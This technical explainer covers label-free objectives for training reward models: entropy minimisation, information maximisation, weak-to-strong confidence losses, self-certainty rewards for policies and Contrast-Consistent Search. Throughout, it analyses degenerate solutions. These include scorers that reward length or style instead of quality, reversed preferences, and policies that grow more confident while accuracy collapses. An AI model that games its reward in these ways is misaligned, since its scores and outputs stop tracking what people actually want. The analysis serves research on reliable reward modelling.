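# Training reward models from unlabelled preference data: objectives and degenerate solutions

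## Reward models, preference pairs and what is lost without labels

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of language models use these scores to choose between answers and to train other models. They usually train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two candidate answers. A pair is labelled if someone has marked the better answer, and unlabelled otherwise. Labels cost money and people often disagree about them, so researchers have looked for label-free objectives, which are training criteria that use no ground-truth preference labels. However, useless or wrong reward models can also do well on these criteria.

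*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the now standard procedure, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained language model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which of any two answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model. The model trained in this last step is called the policy.

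Best-of-N selection uses the reward model's scores without training anything. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried N up to 32 in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. As N grows, the policy is likely to produce more good answers, but the reward model also has more chances to overrate a bad one.

### From two scores to a probability

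Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The margin m is r(A) − r(B), and the model turns it into a probability with the logistic function σ:

P(A is better than B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred to B, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Negative margins of the same size give the same probabilities that B is preferred.

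Training needs a label y, which is 1 if A is the better answer and 0 if B is. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between label and prediction:

loss = −y log σ(m) − (1 − y) log σ(−m)

Preference labels can also record ties. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to compare short clips of game play. When an annotator judged two clips equally good, each clip received half a vote.

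The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(m) − y. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, so that m = 1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. If the annotator marked A, the loss is 0.31 and the slope is −0.27, so a training step widens the margin. If the annotator marked B, the loss is 1.31 and the slope is +0.73, so the step shrinks the margin, and does so more strongly because the prediction was wrong. The text and scores are the same in both cases, so y alone determines the direction of the update. Without y, neither the loss nor its slope is defined for this pair.

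Labels also limit the model's confidence. A margin of 10 in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 10, so if a model makes some mistakes, inflating its margins increases its loss on those pairs.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. OpenAI removed the ambiguity by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

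A reward model trained this way learns whatever preferences its labels express, good or bad. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the preference frequencies in the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. If annotators reliably favour something other than quality, the model that minimises the loss will assign it higher reward too.

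### How researchers measure a reward model

The usual benchmark for reward models is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt, often with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a factual error. A reward model wins a comparison if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random scores win 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the first version.

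Scores on the new benchmark correlate well with results in best-of-N selection but are less reliable for predicting training results. Malik and colleagues found that a policy could still train poorly with a high-scoring reward model if the two came from different model families. The scores also don't carry over to every kind of text. The reward model at the top of their table, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, scored 84.1%. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on pairs of long research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, and it scored 68%, where chance is 50%.

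### Reasons to do without labels

The plainest reason to avoid human labels is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on wages from an earlier crowdwork project. A sample written by one language model and labelled by another cost between one and two cents. On helpfulness, the cheaper data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where both were tested. However, a language model also decided the win rates, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that supplied the labels. A language model used to decide which answer is better, or whether an answer is right, is called a judge. Using a judge does not entirely remove the need for human labels, since developers usually train judges on human feedback beforehand.

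Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. According to Lambert and colleagues, such disagreement limits accuracy on older preference test sets to 60 to 70%. People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. They kept their preference in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had at first called one answer only slightly better.

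*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives two reasons not to treat all this as noise that a better objective would remove: some annotators have no settled preference to report, and some disagreements come from different values. An objective without labels does not settle a conflict of values; at best it favours one side without anyone having chosen which.

The most ambitious reason to train without labels is that people cannot judge some tasks well. Three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports for Liu and colleagues. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team discarded any case still in dispute. Labelling this way is slow even for a benchmark of 331 items, and training needs far more. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that good human supervision may be impossible to get for models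 with superhuman abilities.

### What can stand in for the label

When preference pairs have no labels, the largest resource a researcher still has is what the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining text of a base model (a language model not yet trained on instructions or preferences) includes a great deal about what is true, correct or helpful. Wen and colleagues argue that the model already has these concepts and that further training only has to draw them out.

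One way to draw them out is in-context learning, in which the user puts worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. As a baseline, the same team filled the prompt with labelled comparisons, up to 160 of them for one dataset. Instead of human labels, the examples can carry pseudo-labels, which a model produces and the researcher treats as true. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method of that paper, searches for a set of pseudo-labels that predict one another. These methods work only for distinctions with high salience, meaning those a model readily picks out of the data without being told to, so they cannot recover a private taste that nobody could guess from the answers.

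Logic also rules out some combinations of labels. If A is better than B, then B is not better than A, and two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. But these constraints don't determine which of the remaining combinations is true.

Sometimes the way a pair was made shows which answer is better. Ibarz and colleagues automatically preferred clips of a human expert to early clips of their agent. Fan and colleagues scored the true continuation of a web document above continuations from elsewhere. Li and colleagues took a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", changed the fence to blue, and trained the model to score the original higher. These comparisons take little effort to make and are usually right, but they show only that an original is better than a damaged copy, not which of two ordinary answers is better.

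A few labels from another source can still serve a limited purpose, such as choosing which layer of the network to read. Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark only for this and trained with no human preference labels.

### Five ways to fail

A degenerate solution does well on an objective without tracking which answer is better. Five failures recur in work on label-free objectives. Four are degenerate solutions, and the fifth, reversal, tracks quality but ranks worse answers above better ones.

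- *Indifference*: every comparison gets a probability of one half. A reward model that scores every answer 0 is perfectly consistent, since its verdicts never conflict.
- *Same-label collapse*: every item gets the same label, whatever its content. If a classifier calls every claim true, each of its labels is easy to predict from the rest.
- *Reversal*: the model has found the right distinction but prefers the worse answer. It separates sound proofs from flawed ones and gives the flawed ones the higher score.
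- *Wrong-feature solution*: the ranking is confident and consistent but follows something other than quality. The longer answer always wins.
- *Scale growth*: margins grow without limit because the objective rewards confidence. Multiplying every score by ten turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.99995 and changes no ranking.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that locate the first wrong step in a solution, reports same-label collapse in early experiments. The objective favoured marking every solution wrong at step one, or marking every solution free of errors. The paper attributes this to in-context learning, because a model given a prompt full of identical labels assigns a high probability to another identical label.

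Wrong features are the best documented of the five, and labels do not prevent them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the observation that reward models exploit surface cues that predict the chosen answer in their training data. Weaker labels make the problem worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the labels carried no information about quality.

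Pairs with a built-in answer can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a scorer to rank an image's own caption above another image's caption. It ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but scored below the untrained model on a benchmark, because it had learned to rely on length and style. Its high training accuracy measured how well it had learned this shortcut. Another of their scorers learned to rank human captions above machine-written ones and scored 36% on the benchmark, which is worse than chance.

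### Scalar scorers and True/False classifiers

Whether same-label collapse can happen depends partly on the form of the model. A scalar scorer gives each answer a separate numerical score, so if the margin is m when a pair is presented in the order A, B, it is −m in the order B, A. The two probabilities, σ(m) and σ(−m), add up to one. The scorer therefore cannot rate the first answer as better in both orders. The closest it can come is a margin of zero, which means indifference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this property anti-symmetry and asks whether reward modelling needs it. The property is useful when there are no labels because it rules out same-label collapse by construction.

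A True/False classifier instead takes both answers as input, together with a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and outputs the probability that the claim is true. Swapping the answers produces a new text, and nothing in the network forces its outputs for the two texts to be consistent, so it can label both claims true. Researchers have to add a consistency rule themselves. Wen and colleagues count a violation whenever "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" receive the same label.

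### Why confidence and consistency cannot fix the sign

Neither anti-symmetry nor the added rule prevents reversal. Changing the sign of every score from any scorer r gives a new scorer, −r, which turns each margin m into −m and each probability p into 1 − p. The two scorers are equally confident, because p and 1 − p are equally far from one half and have the same entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)). They are also equally consistent. The probabilities for the two orders of a pair still add up to one, and if r ranks A above B above C, then −r ranks C above B above A, again without a cycle. Any criterion built only from confidence and consistency therefore gives r and −r the same value, even when r picks the better answer in 90% of pairs and −r picks it in 10%.

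The labelled loss can distinguish r from −r. On a pair where A is better, the losses of −r and r differ by the margin m, so across a dataset the loss is lower for whichever scorer has the larger total margin on the pairs it ranks correctly.

Factors outside the objective can still influence which solution training reaches, especially the starting point. A pretrained model that already leans towards better answers may end up at r because r is nearer, but nothing in the objective makes this happen.

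The same ambiguity arises when the comparisons are labelled but the labellers' reliability is unknown. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from several experts along with a trust value for each, which is negative for experts who systematically mislead. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust values fits the comparisons equally well. They note that adding a constant to the reward is harmless, but reversing its sign means learning the wrong behaviour. To determine the sign, they assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where that assumption held, their method found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

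The sign of r is a single bit, so a few trustworthy labels can usually determine it. If r is right on 75% of pairs, a majority vote over eleven correctly labelled pairs favours r over −r about 97% of the time. Ruling out a wrong feature takes more labels. Suppose a rule such as "prefer the longer answer" is right on 65% of pairs, with errors independent of r's. The expected gap in accuracy between r and this rule reaches two standard errors only after about 170 labelled pairs.

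## Entropy minimisation: rewarding confident preferences

The simplest label-free objective rewards a model for being sure of its preferences. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted preference, p = σ(m):

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy minimisation trains the model to lower the average of H(p) over all pairs. H(p) is highest at a margin of 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms). It falls to 0.688 nats at a margin of 0.2, 0.365 at a margin of 2 and 0.040 at a margin of 5. Negative margins of the same size give the same values. Indifference is therefore the worst possible solution, and the objective's main strength is that it rules this out.

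### How an update changes the margin

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The slope of H with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −m, because the margin is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

dH/dm = −m p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the sign of m alone sets the direction of the update, which moves the margin further from zero. In the labelled loss, the label can shrink or reverse a margin. Here the model's current ranking of a pair takes the place of the label, so an update on that pair only strengthens that ranking.

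The push is strongest at moderate margins. The slope's magnitude is 0.05 at a margin of 0.2, peaks at 0.22 near 1.5 and falls to 0.03 at 5. Pairs on which the model has a moderate preference therefore contribute most to training, while near-ties and settled pairs contribute little. But the slope is zero at no finite margin except 0, so the other margins keep slowly growing in size. Neural networks are prone to this scale growth. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) notes that a high-capacity network can satisfy the objective by producing very large outputs.

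### A worked example with quality and length

In an example with four pairs of answers, A and B, A is better in pairs 1 and 2 and longer in pairs 1 and 3, so quality and length favour different answers in pairs 2 and 3. Four scorers use quality, negative quality, length and negative length respectively, each multiplied by a scale k.

| Scorer | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Correct | Average entropy at k = 2, 5 and 10 |
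|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +k | +k | −k | −k | 4 of 4 | 0.365, 0.040, 0.0005 |
| Length | +k | −k | +k | −k | 2 of 4 | 0.365, 0.040, 0.0005 |
| Negative length | −k | +k | −k | +k | 2 of 4 | 0.365, 0.040, 0.0005 |
| Negative quality | −k | −k | +k | +k | 0 of 4 | 0.365, 0.040, 0.0005 |

The loss approaches zero as k grows for the correct scorer, its reversal and both wrong-feature solutions, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

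Now suppose a scorer combines the two features, starting with a weight of 0.3 on quality and 0.5 on length. Its margins on the four pairs are 0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, so it gets pairs 2 and 3 wrong. Each update moves all four margins further from zero, and the scorer ends up ranking by length with near certainty. With the same training data and objective, but starting weights of 0.5 on quality and 0.3 on length, it ends up ranking by quality.

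In this example the pairs do not interfere with one another, but real pairs can share weights in ways that let an update on one pair reverse the ranking of another. Suppose that in pair X, A leads by 3 units of quality and 1 unit of length, and that in pair Y, A leads by 1 unit of quality but trails by 1 unit of length. With weights of 0.3 on quality and 0.5 on length, X has a margin of 1.4 and Y has a margin of −0.2, which ranks Y incorrectly. One gradient step of size 1 on the summed entropy moves Y to about +0.15, because X raises the weight on quality. However, if A leads in X by 1 unit of quality and 3 of length, and the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the same step moves Y from a correct +0.2 to about −0.15. Entropy minimisation can therefore change some rankings, but it pulls uncertain pairs towards the ranking favoured by whichever feature makes the model confident about the other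 pairs.

### The assumption behind the idea

This pull is useful if the clear-cut feature is the one that matters. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed the method in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004) for problems where most examples are unlabelled. They kept the usual loss on the labelled examples and added the entropy on the unlabelled ones, multiplied by a weight λ. Unlabelled examples, they point out, give no information about the labels unless one assumes some link between the two. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that the boundary between them lies where data are sparse. A classifier is uncertain near its boundary, so making it confident on every example pushes the boundary away from the data.

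Grandvalet and Bengio tested this on two artificial clusters of points in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled points and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every point had its label. The unlabelled points helped most where the clusters overlapped least. Another test violated the assumption by having the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. Entropy minimisation did no harm there, because cross-validation chose a λ close to zero. Cross-validation compares settings on held-out labelled points, so it can't be used without labels.

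Preference pairs often violate the assumption too. The boundary of a scalar scorer is a margin of zero, so a sparse boundary would require few pairs to be nearly equal in quality, but two answers sampled from the same policy are often about equally good. Other features can separate the pairs much more cleanly. For example, one answer may use bullet points and the other prose, or one may refuse and the other comply. A scorer that ranks answers by such a feature can be confident about almost every pair, and so reach a low entropy sooner than one that ranks them by quality.

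The objective also penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. The labelled loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it averages 0.67. Entropy minimisation pushes the margin away from zero, and at a margin of 5 the same loss averages 2.01, even though the scorer scores the more popular answer higher. *CAST* (2023), a self-training method for tabular data, addresses the related problem of confident mistakes. When a model is trained on its own confident predictions as hard pseudo-labels, errors among them disrupt its learning of the boundaries between classes.

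### Adding a balance term

Entropy alone does not exclude same-label collapse in a True/False classifier. If the classifier calls every claim true with certainty, its entropy is zero, which is a perfect score. Information maximisation adds a second term to prevent this. It minimises

average of H(p) − H(average of p)

The first term is low when individual predictions are confident, and the second lowers the total most when "true" and "false" are equally common overall. The negative of this total is the mutual information between the input and the predicted label, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label.

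| Solution | Average of H(p) | H(average of p) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, every claim at 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Classifier, every claim true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, half true and half false, all with certainty | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Scalar scorer, any ranking with very large margins | near 0 | 0.693 | near −0.693 |

Same-label collapse now scores no higher than indifference, and a confident, even split scores higher than both. However, the objective rewards every such split equally. A classifier that labels a claim "true" whenever the claim favours the longer answer gets the full reward, and so does one that always favours the answer printed first, provided each pair comes with one claim for each answer.

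The balance term has no effect on a scalar scorer that is given each pair in both orders. The scorer's two predictions are p and 1 − p, which average one half whatever the scores are, so the term is always log 2 and its gradient is zero. It therefore cannot exclude reversal, a wrong-feature solution or scale growth. Same-label collapse is already impossible for a scalar scorer.

Showing each pair in only one order can make matters worse. Suppose the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs. A confident and correct scorer then has an average prediction of 0.8, with an entropy of 0.500, so it does worse on this term than a scorer that makes enough mistakes to reach an even split. Randomising the order avoids this, but the term then barely distinguishes one scorer from another.

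### The confidence loss in weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI had some success with a related loss in a setting where labels exist but are unreliable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels this method recovered. Their auxiliary confidence loss combines two cross-entropies:

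loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, hardened prediction)

The hardened prediction is 1 if the strong model's prediction exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the second term rewards the model for making its existing predictions more confident. The weight α rises to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest models, over the first fifth of training. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half of the predictions exceed it. Even if the model rates "true" as more likely for every example, half of the batch still gets "false" as the target, which counters same-label collapse.

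On 22 language classification tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels. Adding the entropy itself instead of the hardened predictions helped in early experiments that trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, but in full fine-tuning it generally did less well than the main loss. The entropy version gave negative results when one class was much more common than the other, or without the balancing step.

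These results depend on the weak labels. When the supervisor is right more often than wrong, a student with reversed preferences disagrees with most of the labels and incurs a higher loss. Entropy alone does not distinguish correct preferences from reversed ones.

Reward modelling was the hardest setting in the study. On the preference data behind ChatGPT, plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The gains Burns and colleagues report for the confidence loss come from the classification tasks. The loss's balancing threshold would add little to a scalar scorer, because about half the predictions already exceed 0.5 when pairs are in random order. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) retested the loss with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness dataset and found a slight improvement. It kept α at 0.2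 because the confidence term was unstable with small batches.

A different use of unlabelled comparisons, with no objective that rewarded confidence, did help reward modelling. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people had preferred, and then trained it on the weak labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the strong model used as the ceiling the same extra step. They explain the gain by salience, since training on many such answers may make the relevant differences easier for the model to pick out. Some of the gain may also come from the answers themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

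### Language models trained on their own confidence

The largest body of evidence on confidence objectives comes from training policies, not reward models. A policy writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers have used the certainty of these predictions, or the agreement among several finished answers, as a reward. Most experiments use mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked later to see whether the training helped.

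Several papers reported large gains from entropy minimisation in 2025. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to lower the average entropy of the tokens it generated for a single prompt. After ten training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. EM-RL, developed by Agarwal and colleagues the same year, uses the negative sum of the token entropies as a reward in reinforcement learning, according to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025).

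Zhao and colleagues' method, INTUITOR, rewards self-certainty, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The policy writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, close to the 63.6% it reached with a reward for correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test outside the training data, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with the correctness reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, but it initially produced repetitive text, so some of that gain may reflect learning to write a readable answer.

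Self-certainty would encourage scale growth even more strongly than entropy if applied to preferences. With two options, its slope with respect to the margin is p − 0.5. At a margin of 5, this is 0.49, compared with 0.03 for entropy. As the margin grows, the slope approaches 0.5 instead of zero, so self-certainty increases almost linearly and without limit.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMPO, which lowers entropy over the meanings of whole answers instead of over tokens. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and rewards each answer by the share of the sample in its group. This is closely related to rewarding the majority answer. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics from 30.7% to 48.1%, and the general Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects,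 from 32.1% to 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the objective permits trivial solutions, such as giving the most common answer without careful reasoning. They therefore train only on questions with moderate entropy, leaving out those where the answers vary widely and those where they already agree.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to better selection among lines of reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining. Gao and colleagues similarly describe entropy minimisation as a tool for shaping the model's distribution rather than a way of learning. Both accounts fit the gradient above, which strengthens the model's existing preferences, and would explain why the results depend so much on the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 23.6% to 24.3% on average. A Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning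 fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

Gao and colleagues' main results also relied on information that the objective does not use. They chose the training prompt by checking how often the model's sampled answers were correct, which requires knowing the correct answer. Their comparison across models reports peak scores, and runs with the same settings but different random seeds could differ by a factor of two. Average accuracy peaked near the tenth step and then declined while entropy continued to fall.

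### What happens when training continues

The same pattern appeared in later comparisons with longer runs. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards and tested them on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Entropy | Self-certainty | JURY-RL | Correct answers |
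|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 33.50 | 29.75 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 27.72 | 28.39 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.17 | 40.95 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Both confidence rewards helped the two Qwen models a good deal but barely helped Llama. On a separate validation set of 5,000 problems, accuracy under both rewards rose at first and then collapsed.

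JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues' own method, avoided this by adding an outside check. It takes the most common answer among the policy's samples as a candidate, then tries to confirm it with a pipeline built on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Answers that match the candidate earn a reward only if the pipeline confirms it. Otherwise the method slightly penalises the majority answer and spreads a small corrective reward, which sums to zero, over the whole group. Translating the problems into formal statements introduces errors, but 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Formal proof can't settle questions such as which of two letters of condolence is kinder.

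The clearest evidence that a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate comes from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They continued INTUITOR's training on three models, and all three improved early and then deteriorated. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept increasing while validation accuracy fell to zero. INTUITOR still looks useful if models are evaluated at their best checkpoint (a saved copy from some point in training). Qwen3-1.7B, for example, then averaged 43.5% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before training. But finding that checkpoint requires a validation set with known answers.

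Lu and colleagues also trained separate models on different parts of the certainty ranking within an answer. Rewarding only the most certain 10% of tokens produced fast gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the early improvement. Their method, SIF, compares answers to the same problem at several points in this ranking. It gives a reward of 1 to an answer that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest, so certainty beyond that threshold earns no extra reward. SIF's final checkpoints beat INTUITOR's best checkpoints on all three models, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. SIF's reward is more stable, but it still measures relative confidence.

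### How far this carries over to reward models

A policy trained on its own confidence changes the answers it learns from, so its mistakes can compound until the output degenerates. A reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs cannot fail this way because its training data doesn't change. Once its margins are large, the gradient shrinks and the ranking largely stops changing, so the more likely failure is a confident ranking that stays as wrong as it was early in training. The gains seen in policies may also not carry over to reward models. In mathematics, confidence and agreement have some connection with truth because correct answers to a problem coincide while wrong ones tend to differ, but that connection is not guaranteed for helpfulness or style.

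The closest direct test on reward models comes from Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They used Mistral-7B, an open language model, and ranked pairs of answers in two ways. One was to prompt the model to compare the answers, and the other was to score each answer by how much more likely it was under the trained model than under a reference model. When the model was trained with an existing method that uses self-generated preferences, the two rankings disagreed on about half of the pairs.

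Zhou and colleagues trained the two rankings to agree on unlabelled pairs. Whenever one ranking's confidence exceeded 70%, the loss pulled the other towards it and added the other's entropy. They included the entropy term because the two could otherwise agree perfectly by both predicting 0.5. To guard against relying on the wrong features, they prompted the judge with the answers in both orders and, in some rounds, subtracted a penalty for length. The model then learned from the pairs on which both rankings agreed.

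After three rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following that corrects for length, rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Training on preferences from a separate, conventionally trained reward model gave 15.9%. The two rankings were more accurate on the RewardBench pairs where they agreed than either was overall, although this leaves out the pairs on which they conflicted. Answers roughly doubled in length over the three rounds despite the length penalty.

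The entropy term's contribution to this result is unclear. Removing the whole agreement loss, including the entropy term, from the last round lowered the win rate from 24.9% to 22.7%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the entropy term separately, and no published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on entropy alone.

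## Contrast-Consistent Search: rewarding consistent answers to a claim and its negation

Entropy minimisation scores each prediction separately. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) also compares predictions with one another, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to recover correct answers from a language model even when its output is false, for example because it repeats a common misconception. CCS therefore doesn't use the output. It searches the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text, for a pattern that separates true claims from false ones.

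### How the method works

1. Turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token. The model's weights never change.
3. Normalise the two groups separately. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
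4. Train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the logistic function. Its outputs, p+ and p−, are the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true.
5. Answer "yes" if the average of p+ and 1 − p− is above 0.5.

Step 3 prevents a form of same-label collapse. Without it, the probe could detect the last word, give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text 0, and so answer "yes" to every question with perfect consistency. After normalisation, the weighted sum has the same average across the "Yes" texts as across the "No" texts, so a linear probe can't separate them by the last word alone.

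The probe minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all contrast pairs:

consistency = (p+ − (1 − p−))²

confidence = min(p+, p−)²

| p+, p− | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The consistency term alone does not penalise indifference, since (0.5, 0.5) scores as well as (0.9, 0.1). The confidence term raises the loss for indifference to 0.25. Used alone, it would not penalise a probe that classifies both texts as false, but the consistency term does.

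Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common sense. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly (after adjusting the outputs so that each answer was equally common) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording than direct prompting was. A simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and classifies by the direction in which these differences vary most, averaged 70.1%. That method has no consistency term, so most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation.

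### Applying it to preferences

For an unlabelled preference pair, the claim is that answer A is better than answer B. The contrast pair can be this claim followed by "True" and by "False", or the two claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The second version doesn't allow for ties. If the answers are equally good, both claims are false, but assigning probability 0 to both gives a loss of 1.

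With a scalar scorer, the consistency term is always zero, because the probabilities for the two orders, p+ = σ(m) and p− = σ(−m), where m is the margin, add up to one whether the scorer is right, wrong or untrained. That leaves only the confidence term, σ(−|m|)², which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.072 at m = 1 and 0.014 at m = 2. CCS therefore becomes another way of rewarding large margins.

The confidence term pushes harder than entropy at small margins and more weakly at large ones. At a margin of 0.2, the magnitude of its slope is 0.22, compared with 0.05 for entropy. At a margin of 5, it is below 0.0001, compared with 0.03 for entropy. Scale growth therefore slows sooner, but the strongest push falls on near-ties, where the scorer's current ranking is least reliable.

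### Which direction means "true"

A True/False probe gets more from the consistency term, but reversal is still possible, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss.

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by computing the test accuracy for both directions and reporting the higher one. This uses the test labels, and the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. With 400 test questions, a classifier that guessed at random would average about 52% under this rule. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements made by language models, instead uses training labels to set the direction of its CCS probe. This is fairer because it makes the choice before testing, but it still needs some labels.

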